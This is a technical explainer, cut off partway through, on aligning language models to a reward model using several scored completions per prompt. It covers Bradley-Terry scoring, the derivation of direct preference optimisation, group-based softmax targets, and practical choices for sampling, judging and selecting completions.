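# Aligning a language model to a reward model with several sampled completions per prompt

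## From one preferred answer to several scored answers

Preference optimisation is a stage of training that adjusts a large language model that already follows instructions so that it more often produces the kind of answer people prefer. The best-known method learns from pairs of answers to the same question, with the better answer in each pair labelled. A more general method samples several answers to each question, scores each one with a second model, and trains the language model until its probabilities for those answers reproduce the pattern in the scores. Learning from pairs is a special case of this method and already involves most of its mathematics.

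### Policies, completions and reward models

A *prompt* $x$ is the text given to the model, and a *completion* $y$ is one full answer from the model. The model produces a completion one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in $y$ gives the probability of the whole completion, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. A language model viewed as a probability distribution over completions for each prompt is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule that picks an agent's next action.

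A *reward model* takes a prompt and a completion and returns a single number $r(x,y)$, higher for better answers. The usual construction, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, is a language model with one small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a score. The training data are pairs of completions in which a person, or another model, has marked the better one. Such data contain no scores, so something has to connect scores to choices. That something is normally the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ as

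$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over the pairs.

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and a reward model scores four completions:

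- A, correct and clear: 2.0
- B, correct but wordy: 1.5
- C, vague: 0.0
- D, wrong: −1.0

Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B with probability $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ and beats D with probability $\sigma(3) = 0.95$. Adding 10 to all four scores changes neither probability, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A score of 2.0 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other completions for the same prompt.

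Lambert calls Bradley-Terry a useful approximation, but it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three scores can produce that cycle.

### The objective and its best solution

Given a reward model, the obvious plan is to raise the policy's average score. Done without restraint this goes wrong, because the policy moves towards strange texts on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this training:

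$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model can score accurately. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

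This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over completions from $\pi$, so they fit under one expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\tfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right] - \log Z(x).$$

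Here $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the number that makes the denominator add up to one over all completions. The denominator is then a proper probability distribution, the expectation is a KL divergence, and $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

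Each completion's new probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$, A's half-point lead over B multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $e^{5} \approx 148$.

The difficulty is computing $Z(x)$, a sum over every text the model could produce. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of just 100 tokens, the sum has $10^{500}$ terms. One could estimate it by drawing completions from the reference policy and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$, but for small $\beta$ a few rare completions dominate the average, so a reliable estimate takes many samples. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer scoring 3.0 that the sample happened to miss would count 22,000 times as much as A. Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating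 $Z$ takes a lot of computation even with a trained reward model. Before their paper, the usual way to avoid $Z$ was reinforcement learning, which improves the objective step by step with fresh samples and never computes $\pi^*$ directly. That works, but it requires generating text throughout training, and the original recipe kept several large models running at once.

### Direct preference optimisation

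Rafailov and colleagues found that, for pairs, nobody needs $Z$. Let $\rho^*(y) = \pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which the best policy raises or lowers the probability of a completion. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the completion. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

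$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho^*(y_1) - \beta\log\rho^*(y_2)\big).$$

The right-hand side now needs only probabilities of single completions, which a language model can compute. Put the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for what the literature calls the *implicit reward*. For a preferred completion $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

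$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the reward model's training loss with the implicit reward replacing the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that discarding $\beta\log Z(x)$ loses no generality. Adding any prompt-dependent constant to the rewards changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy, and under mild conditions every reward function has an equivalent of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

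The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Each step raises the probability of the preferred completion relative to the rejected one. The weight on a pair's gradient is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the preferred completion's implicit reward rises above the rejected one's. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half.

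In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, then the standard algorithm). It matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. In Lambert's later reading of the literature, DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, and developers keep using it mainly because it is much simpler.

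### What a single pair leaves out

Preference datasets often contain more than pairs. The widely used UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four completions each, and GPT-4 rated every completion on a scale up to ten. DPO takes pairs of completions without scores, so developers reduce the data to that form. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which the makers of the chat model Zephyr followed. Developers keep the highest-scoring completion, pair it with one of the other three at random, and discard the remaining two completions and all four scores.

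For the sky example, the recipe produces one of three pairs, each with probability one third:

| Pair kept | Score gap | Chance that A wins (Bradley-Terry) | Label in the DPO dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.62 | A wins |
| A and C | 2.0 | 0.88 | A wins |
| A and D | 3.0 | 0.95 | A wins |

The last column is the same in every row, so DPO receives the same label for a near-tie between two correct answers as for a clear win over a wrong one. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "which response is better" from "how much better".

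Losing the score gap also means that, on a pair with a single fixed label, the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite gap $z$ between the implicit rewards, because $-\log\sigma(z)$ keeps falling as $z$ grows. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, makes this point, and Sun and colleagues express it algebraically by writing DPO as their score-matching loss with the target gap set to infinity. If many human judges labelled A against B and 62% chose A, the loss averaged over their labels would have its minimum at a gap of about 0.5. But datasets typically hold one label per pair, and when a reward model supplies it, the higher score always wins. The final gap then depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and what the policy learns from other prompts, not on how far apart the scores are.

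If the random draw pairs B with A, training pushes B down relative to A, even though B is the second-best of the four answers. C and D, which are both worse, receive no direct push. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that a single lost comparison, perhaps a noisy one, can push down a sample that is strong within its group.

Discarding the extra completions and discarding the score sizes lose information in separate ways, and the experiments give separate evidence on how much each matters in practice.

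In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on more completions without using their scores in the loss. They sampled candidates from several models and used a reward model's scores only to put the top eight in a positive set and the bottom eight in a negative set. They then compared four losses that use the whole group with DPO on one random pair per prompt. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average over all benchmarks was 48.5 with DPO and between 50.9 and 52.0 with the group losses. For a 32-billion-parameter model, with groups of eight in total, it rose from 56.5 to between 57.5 and 59.6. For a 4-billion-parameter model, none of the group losses exceeded DPO's average of 32.8, although Leng and colleagues describe the gain as consistent. The group losses' advantage narrowed when the single pair consisted of the best and the worst completion, so part of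 the weakness of the usual recipe comes from drawing the loser at random.

They also give a reason why groups should help, at least for the loss that averages DPO over every positive-negative pair. Let $g_{\text{pair}}$ be the gradient from one random pair, $g_{\text{all}}$ the average over all pairs in the group, and $\mu$ their common mean. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\text{pair}}-\mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\text{all}}-\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\text{pair}}-g_{\text{all}}\|^2.$$

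Both gradients point in the same direction on average, but the single-pair gradient is noisier because it depends on which pair is drawn. In the sky example, one step might lower B and the next might lower D, whereas the full group would lower B, C and D in the same step, each by a moderate amount.

The evidence for using score sizes is thinner. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten. DPO on the usual pairs scored 7.34. DPO summed over all six pairs in each group, which uses every completion but no score sizes, scored 7.38. Their own method, InfoNCA, which uses all four completions and their scores, reached 7.63. But in human comparisons with plain DPO, InfoNCA won 56.9%, slightly less than the 58.1% won by a version of DPO that pairs the best completion with each of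 the other three and also ignores score sizes. MT-Bench results are also noisy. Sun and colleagues, who repeated training runs three times, found that MT-Bench could not reliably separate two training sets, although the difference was clear when measured by average reward. Using whole groups therefore has decent experimental support, but the case for using score sizes so far rests more on the argument about finite targets than on these results.

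### The general task

A middle course is to keep the order of the completions and drop their scores. Rafailov and colleagues describe a version of DPO that does this in an appendix, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. In this model, the judge picks the best of all the completions, then the best of those left, and so on. But a ranking doesn't record how far apart the scores are, so the order A, B, C, D would be the same whether B had scored 1.9 or 0.1.

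Scores also take little effort to collect. Rating $G$ completions takes $G$ judgements, while comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on rankings of four to nine completions per prompt, each equivalent to 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

The general task therefore starts from data of the form: one prompt $x$, $G$ completions $y_1,\dots,y_G$, and $G$ scores $s_1,\dots,s_G$. The completions of one prompt together with their scores make up a *group*. Each group gives rise to two *winning-response distributions*, which assign every completion a probability of being the winner. The reward model's version is the *target distribution* $q$, and the policy's version is $p$:

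$$q_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad\qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}.$$

Both use the softmax, the function that exponentiates each number in a list and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The *reward temperature* $\tau$ controls how much of $q$'s probability goes to the top-scoring completion. Training changes the weights $\theta$ to move $p$ towards $q$, which stays fixed.

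The sum in the denominator of $p$ has only $G$ terms. $Z(x)$ cancels again because adding $\beta\log Z(x)$ to every implicit reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The two distributions agree exactly when $\hat r_\theta(x,y_i) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_j) = (s_i - s_j)/\tau$ for every pair in the group, so each gap between implicit rewards has a finite target, unlike in DPO. With $\tau = 1$, these targets are also the gaps under the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

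Chen and colleagues derived DPO as a special case of this setting. When $G = 2$ and $\tau$ approaches zero, $q$ puts all its weight on the higher-scored completion. The cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions, then reduces to $-\log p_w$, which is the DPO loss.

The quantity $p_i$ measures how much training has raised the probability of completion $i$ compared with the reference policy, relative to the other completions in the group. It is not the probability that the policy would produce completion $i$. At the start, training has not yet changed any probabilities, so $p_i$ is $1/G$ for every completion, however likely the policy is to produce it.

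Papers differ in their symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | Other notations |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | completions per prompt | $K$ in most papers |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | reference policy | $\mu$ in Chen and colleagues |
| $\beta$ | factor on the log-ratio in the implicit reward | |
| $\tau$ | reward temperature | $\alpha$ in Chen and colleagues; $1/\eta$ in Sun and colleagues |
| $q$ | target distribution, from the scores | "soft labels" in Chen and colleagues |
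| $p$ | the policy's winning-response distribution | $P_\theta$ in *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) |

*Listwise Policy Optimization* differs from the definition above in more than notation, because it compares the policy with the *sampler*, the model that generated the completions, rather than with the reference policy. The two comparisons are the same only if the reference policy is the sampler.

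It also matters which model sampled the completions, but the terms for this are used inconsistently. In reinforcement learning, a completion is *on-policy* if the policy produced it with exactly its current weights, and *off-policy* if it came from anywhere else, such as an older copy of the policy, a different model, or a stored dataset. Lambert notes that writers on preference tuning often use "on-policy" more loosely, for any completion from the same version of the model, such as the checkpoint from which training began. A dataset sampled once from that checkpoint is on-policy in the loose sense throughout training, but in the strict sense only until the first weight update. UltraFeedback's completions came from a variety of other models, so they are off-policy in both senses for nearly any model that trains on them. From here on, "on-policy" has the strict meaning. *Offline* training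 uses completions collected beforehand, while *online* training samples new ones from the policy during training.

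## Sampling the completions and scoring them

To build groups, teams often take the prompts from an existing dataset and discard its answers. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (*Finding the Sweet Spot*, 2025) and Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (*AMPO*, 2025) kept the UltraFeedback prompts and sampled new answers from the model they were about to train. The LLM-jp-4 developers drew most prompts at random from the data of the previous training stage, added some safety-related instructions and sampled four completions per prompt (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026).

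### Temperature and duplicates

Getting different answers to one prompt requires some randomness in the choice of tokens, and the *sampling temperature* $T$ controls how much. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if the only two possible tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at $T=1$, they have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at $T=0.8$. (The reward temperature $\tau$ is a separate parameter that applies to scores.) Xiao and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues sampled at 0.8. The LLM-jp-4 developers used 1.0 with a *top-p* limit of 0.95, so they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

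A higher temperature gives more varied answers but makes long ones less coherent. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, note that the extra randomness is added separately at every token. If each token has at least a 1% chance of leaving the path the model would otherwise follow, the chance of still being on that path after 300 tokens is at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. As an answer gets longer, its later steps therefore become less related to its earlier ones.

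Sampling also produces duplicates. An exact copy adds no information, because both copies have the same score and the same implicit reward, so the difference between their implicit rewards already equals its target of zero. The copy does give that text a second share of the target distribution, and it requires another pass through the model. Near-duplicates are harder to find. The usual tool is an *embedding*, a vector that a separate model computes for each text so that similar meanings give vectors pointing in similar directions.

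### What to store

| Stored for each completion | Use in training |
|---|---|
| The tokens | the policy computes its own probability for them |
| The score $s_i$ | gives the target distribution $q$ |
| $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$ | gives the implicit reward |
| Log-probability under the sampler | shows how far the policy has moved from the model that wrote the answer |
| The sampler's name, temperature and top-p | needed to interpret the row above |

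The reference policy never changes, so one pass per completion is enough to compute its log-probability. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes an online training setup in which the sampler records the log-probability of every token it draws and the training program then computes it again. The second computation is useful because the two results differ. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that fast text generators and training programs load identical weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they use different numerical precision and add numbers in a different order.

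Small errors add up over a long answer. Suppose the programs differ by 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, over 500 tokens. The log-probability is then off by 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward is off by 0.5, as much as A's lead over B in the sky example. Real errors vary in sign and partly cancel, but it is safer to compute the policy's and the reference policy's values with the same program. An easy check is that every implicit reward should be zero, up to rounding, before the first update.

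The record should include the sampler's settings because temperature and top-p change the distribution that the completions come from. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training software, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed their training sampler, 7 sampled from an altered distribution and trained without correcting for it. The settings matter most for methods that use the sampler's probabilities in the update, such as *Listwise Policy Optimization*. For other methods, they only affect which completions enter the group.

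### The cost of scores and comparisons

Comparing every pair in a group of eight completions takes 28 judgements, instead of the 8 needed to score each completion separately. The gap is often wider because language models acting as judges can favour an answer for its position in the prompt. Judging each pair in both orders to address this bias, an overhead that *Think Before You Score* (2026) mentions, raises the number of calls from 28 to 56.

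Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, note that people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to give one an absolute score, and that their comparisons are more reliable. It is therefore sensible to train the reward model on human comparisons and use it to score the groups of completions. The human comparisons should preferably be of near-ties, which Zhao and Jun consider the most informative pairs to label.

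When the scorer is a general language model that writes out a verdict, each call takes a lot of compute, so several 2026 papers try to keep the benefits of comparison with fewer calls. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks eight completions with a seeded knockout tournament of 14 comparisons. On a travel-planning benchmark, the resulting model won 32.5% of its comparisons with fixed reference answers, against 32.9% for a model trained on all 28 comparisons. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats a random knockout several times and adds up the wins. After one pass through the data, the model trained with three repeats (21 matches) scored 52.3 on a research-report benchmark, against 46.3 for the model trained on all pairs. After the second pass, the all-pairs model was ahead, 50.6 to 47.8. Other numbers of repeats gave equally uneven results, so this experiment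 gives little evidence of how many matches are enough.

*RankBuffer* (2026) needs even fewer judge calls because it keeps a ranked list of old answers for each prompt. The judge places each new answer in the list with one call, and compares new answers directly only when they fall at the same position. Training this way gave an average score of 57.3 on four benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best method that scores each answer separately, although the same model judged answers in both training and evaluation.

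Like any ranking, this one loses the gaps between scores. *RankBuffer* converts ranks into evenly spaced rewards between −1 and 1, which for the sky example gives A, B, C and D the rewards 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. The gap between B and C was three times the gap between A and B, but the two are now equal. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) avoids even spacing by using a Bradley-Terry fit to turn comparisons into scores. It compares each new answer with three opponents, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $G$. Such a fit is more useful than a ranking for a method that needs score gaps.

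### Which properties of the scores matter

Scores have meaning only within a prompt, so NVIDIA warns against comparing them across prompts in the model card for *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) still uses the mean score of a prompt's completions to measure how hard the prompt is, and finds that the resulting order of prompts is partly consistent across reward models. The training loss doesn't guarantee this consistency, and the softmax in $q$ doesn't depend on it.

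The size of the gaps does affect $q$, and it varies widely between reward models. Xiao and colleagues sampled 400 completions for each of two prompts and scored them with two public reward models. The standard deviations of the scores were 0.004 and 0.010 with ArmoRM, and 3.7 and 5.4 with Skywork. Suppose one completion for the first prompt scores a standard deviation above the mean and another scores a standard deviation below it. With a reward temperature of $\tau = 1$, the higher-scoring completion has a 50.2% chance of winning under ArmoRM and a 99.9% chance under Skywork. A temperature tuned for one of these models therefore won't suit the other.

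One remedy is to subtract each group's mean score and divide by its standard deviation, which *DARC* (2026) does before combining several reward models. But this also erases real differences between groups. In an example from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a group with scores 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. In that paper's test, training improved faster and reached higher rewards without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found the same for a Bradley-Terry reward model, but little effect where rewards were sparse and free of noise. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by the same number fixes the scale without erasing the differences between groups.

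When all scores in a group are equal, the target is $1/G$ for every completion. The policy's distribution also starts there, so the group initially provides no training signal. *BEACON* (2025) drops prompts whose 16 completions all received the same score. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each completion with its group's average, equal-score groups never contribute to the reward part of the update. Fitting $p$ to $q$ differs slightly, because such a group pulls its completions level again if training on other prompts has raised one of them more than the rest.

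### Noise within a group

Nearly flat groups are a bigger problem than flat ones because the remaining differences may be mostly error. Suppose every score in the sky example has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model then ranks B above A 24% of the time, but almost never ranks D above A.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt during training. As the policy improved, its answers became more alike and their scores bunched together. When the judge scored the same answers repeatedly, the scores varied about as much between repeats as between answers. On their travel benchmark, GRPO with separately scored answers ended at a 16.4% win rate, where it began, while their tournament method reached 41.8%. But the tournament judge also read the model's reasoning and tool use, and the GRPO judge saw only the final answers, so noise may not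 explain the whole difference.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) measured the noise on more data by running the scoring four times on 500 prompts with eight completions each. Rewards varied substantially less when the judge ranked all the passing answers together than when it scored each alone. This shows that ranking is more consistent but doesn't establish that it is more accurate, since a judge that always put the longest answer first would be perfectly consistent.

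A conventional reward model gives a completion the same score every time, so repeated scoring can't expose its errors. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe a prompt asking for a brief tip. A good answer scored 8, and a long, repetitive one scored 20. The score of 20 raised the group's mean to 9, so in GRPO the good answer received a negative advantage (−0.15) and the bad one a large positive advantage (1.66). A softmax target would do no better, since a lead of 12 at $\tau = 1$ gives the bad answer nearly all the weight. They propose a reward model that predicts a range of plausible scores, calibrate the width of the range on held-out data, and give completions with wide ranges less weight. They report less exploitation of reward errors on three preference datasets.

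### Keeping the whole group or selecting from it

Sampling and scoring a completion take little compute compared with training on it, so some teams generate many more completions than they train on. The ratio $q_i/q_j = e^{(s_i-s_j)/\tau}$ doesn't depend on the other completions, so in principle dropping some leaves the target gaps among the rest unchanged, though the choice of which to keep determines which gaps the policy learns.

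For DPO, the pair usually consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring completions. The LLM-jp-4 developers chose pairs this way from their four samples, but excluded those in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the policy from simply learning differences in length. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the best-and-worst rule improves with more samples. They used ArmoRM to score completions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained with DPO and evaluated the result on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which a judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. Their main measure, a win rate corrected for answer length, was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

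To find out why, they took 200 samples per prompt and picked seven completions by score: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest to the mean $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side of it. These give 21 possible pairs, and with four starting models the experiment produced 84 trained models. With the highest-scoring completion as the preferred one, the corrected win rates were:

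| Rejected completion | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

The row at $\mu-2\sigma$ is the best for every model, and Xiao and colleagues recommend it. For Llama instruct, though, any choice from $\mu-2\sigma$ up to the mean worked about equally well, while the very lowest completion and one close to the top did clearly worse.

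Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that extreme score gaps saturate the DPO loss, but that loss depends on implicit rewards, which start at zero whatever the scores are. The training curves suggest a simpler explanation, that the worst of 200 answers is so odd that the model learns little from telling it apart from the best. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring completions reached the lowest training loss but produced worse models.

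A group of four has no completion at $\mu-2\sigma$, because no score among four can lie more than 1.73 standard deviations from their mean. When fewer completions are sampled, Xiao and colleagues use the highest-scoring of all $n$ as the preferred answer and the lowest of five random samples as the rejected one. They call the lowest of five a proxy for $\mu-2\sigma$, although for normally distributed scores it averages only $1.16\sigma$ below the mean. With this rule, results mostly improved as $n$ grew from 5 to 200. The gain from very large samples is modest. Pairing the highest of 400 completions with the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ gave 49.1%, compared with 48.2% for a DPO result with five samples, which they quote from earlier work on the same model.

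Gupta and colleagues select more than a pair. They sampled 32 completions per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with Skywork, and trained on the best one against $k$ others, using a loss that raises the best answer's share of probability within the selected set. They chose the $k$ rejected answers in three ways:

- *Bottom-k* takes the lowest scores.
- *Coreset* sorts the embeddings into $k$ clusters and takes the lowest-scoring completion from each.
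- *Opt-Select* looks for the set $S$ that minimises $\sum_i e^{\bar r - r_i}\min_{j\in S} d_{ij}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two embeddings and $\bar r$ the mean score, so that every bad answer has a rejected answer near it.

| Selection | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst (SimPO, a DPO variant) | 47.6 | 34.6 |
| Bottom-k | 50.8 | 35.3 |
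| Coreset | 52.4 | 39.4 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6 | 37.9 |

The first row differs from the others in its loss as well as its data, so the fair test of selection is bottom-k against coreset. On AlpacaEval 2 they differ by 1.6 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points for a win rate near 50% on 805 questions. The 4.1-point difference on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions, is stronger evidence that covering different kinds of bad answer helps. Opt-Select is provably optimal if pushing down one answer also pushes down its neighbours in a certain way, but it did slightly worse than simple clustering. The comparison tests ways to choose a subset, but no run trains on all 32 completions, so it doesn't show whether a subset beats the whole group.

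### Keeping groups diverse

Selection can only spread out the answers that sampling has supplied. A common measure of diversity is the average distance between embeddings over all pairs in the group, which *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) writes as

$$D = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big[1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big],$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of completion $i$. That paper varies the first token of the answer, and computes $D$ with the first token removed, to test whether the rest of the text changes too. Xu and colleagues instead let a smaller model from the same family write the early groups. On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model solved more problems than an 8-billion one when both had 32 or more attempts, which suggests that its attempts were more varied.

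Another approach changes the scores to reward diversity as well as quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* introduced DARLING, which uses a trained classifier to sort the group into sets of equivalent answers. As *Creative Priming* (2026) describes it, each completion's reward is its quality score multiplied by $(G-m)/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the size of the group and $m$ is the size of the completion's set. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses embeddings instead of a classifier, and gives no diversity reward when the answers are all too similar for their differences to mean much.

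Multiplying is risky with Bradley-Terry scores because their zero point is arbitrary. If the classifier puts A and B in one set and C and D each in a set of their own, A and B have a factor of two thirds and C and D a factor of 1. The products are 1.33, 1.0, 0 and −1, which keeps the original order. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the preferences, but the products become 8.0, 7.7, 10 and 9, so the vague answer (C) now ranks first and the wrong one (D) second. DGRPO, another method that *Creative Priming* tests, first passes the score through a logistic function, which keeps the quality factor between 0 and 1, but someone still has to choose the threshold at which an answer counts as good.

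## Turning the scores into the reward model's winning-response distribution

The target distribution $q$ is the softmax of the scores divided by the reward temperature $\tau$. Evenly spaced scores show the effect of $\tau$ more clearly than those of the sky example, so take a second prompt whose four completions, $y_1$ to $y_4$, score 2, 1, 0 and −1. At $\tau=1$ the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368. They add up to 11.475, and dividing each by that sum gives the $\tau=1$ column:

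| Completion | Score | $q$ at $\tau=0.5$ | $q$ at $\tau=1$ | $q$ at $\tau=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 2 | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| $y_3$ | 0 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| $y_4$ | −1 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 |

A completion that scores one point higher than another is $e^{1/\tau}$ times as probable, which is 7.4, 2.7 and 1.6 times in the three columns. The probability of $y_1$ approaches one as $\tau$ approaches zero, and all four probabilities approach one quarter as $\tau$ grows.

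As with Bradley-Terry, adding the same number to every score leaves $q$ unchanged, but doubling the scores changes it. Scores of 4, 2, 0 and −2 at $\tau=1$ give the same probabilities as the $\tau=0.5$ column, because the formula depends only on the ratio of score to temperature. Dividing scores by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO often does, is therefore equivalent to using a different temperature for each group.

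Many other formulas would turn higher scores into higher probabilities. Two separate arguments single out the softmax.

### Luce's choice rule

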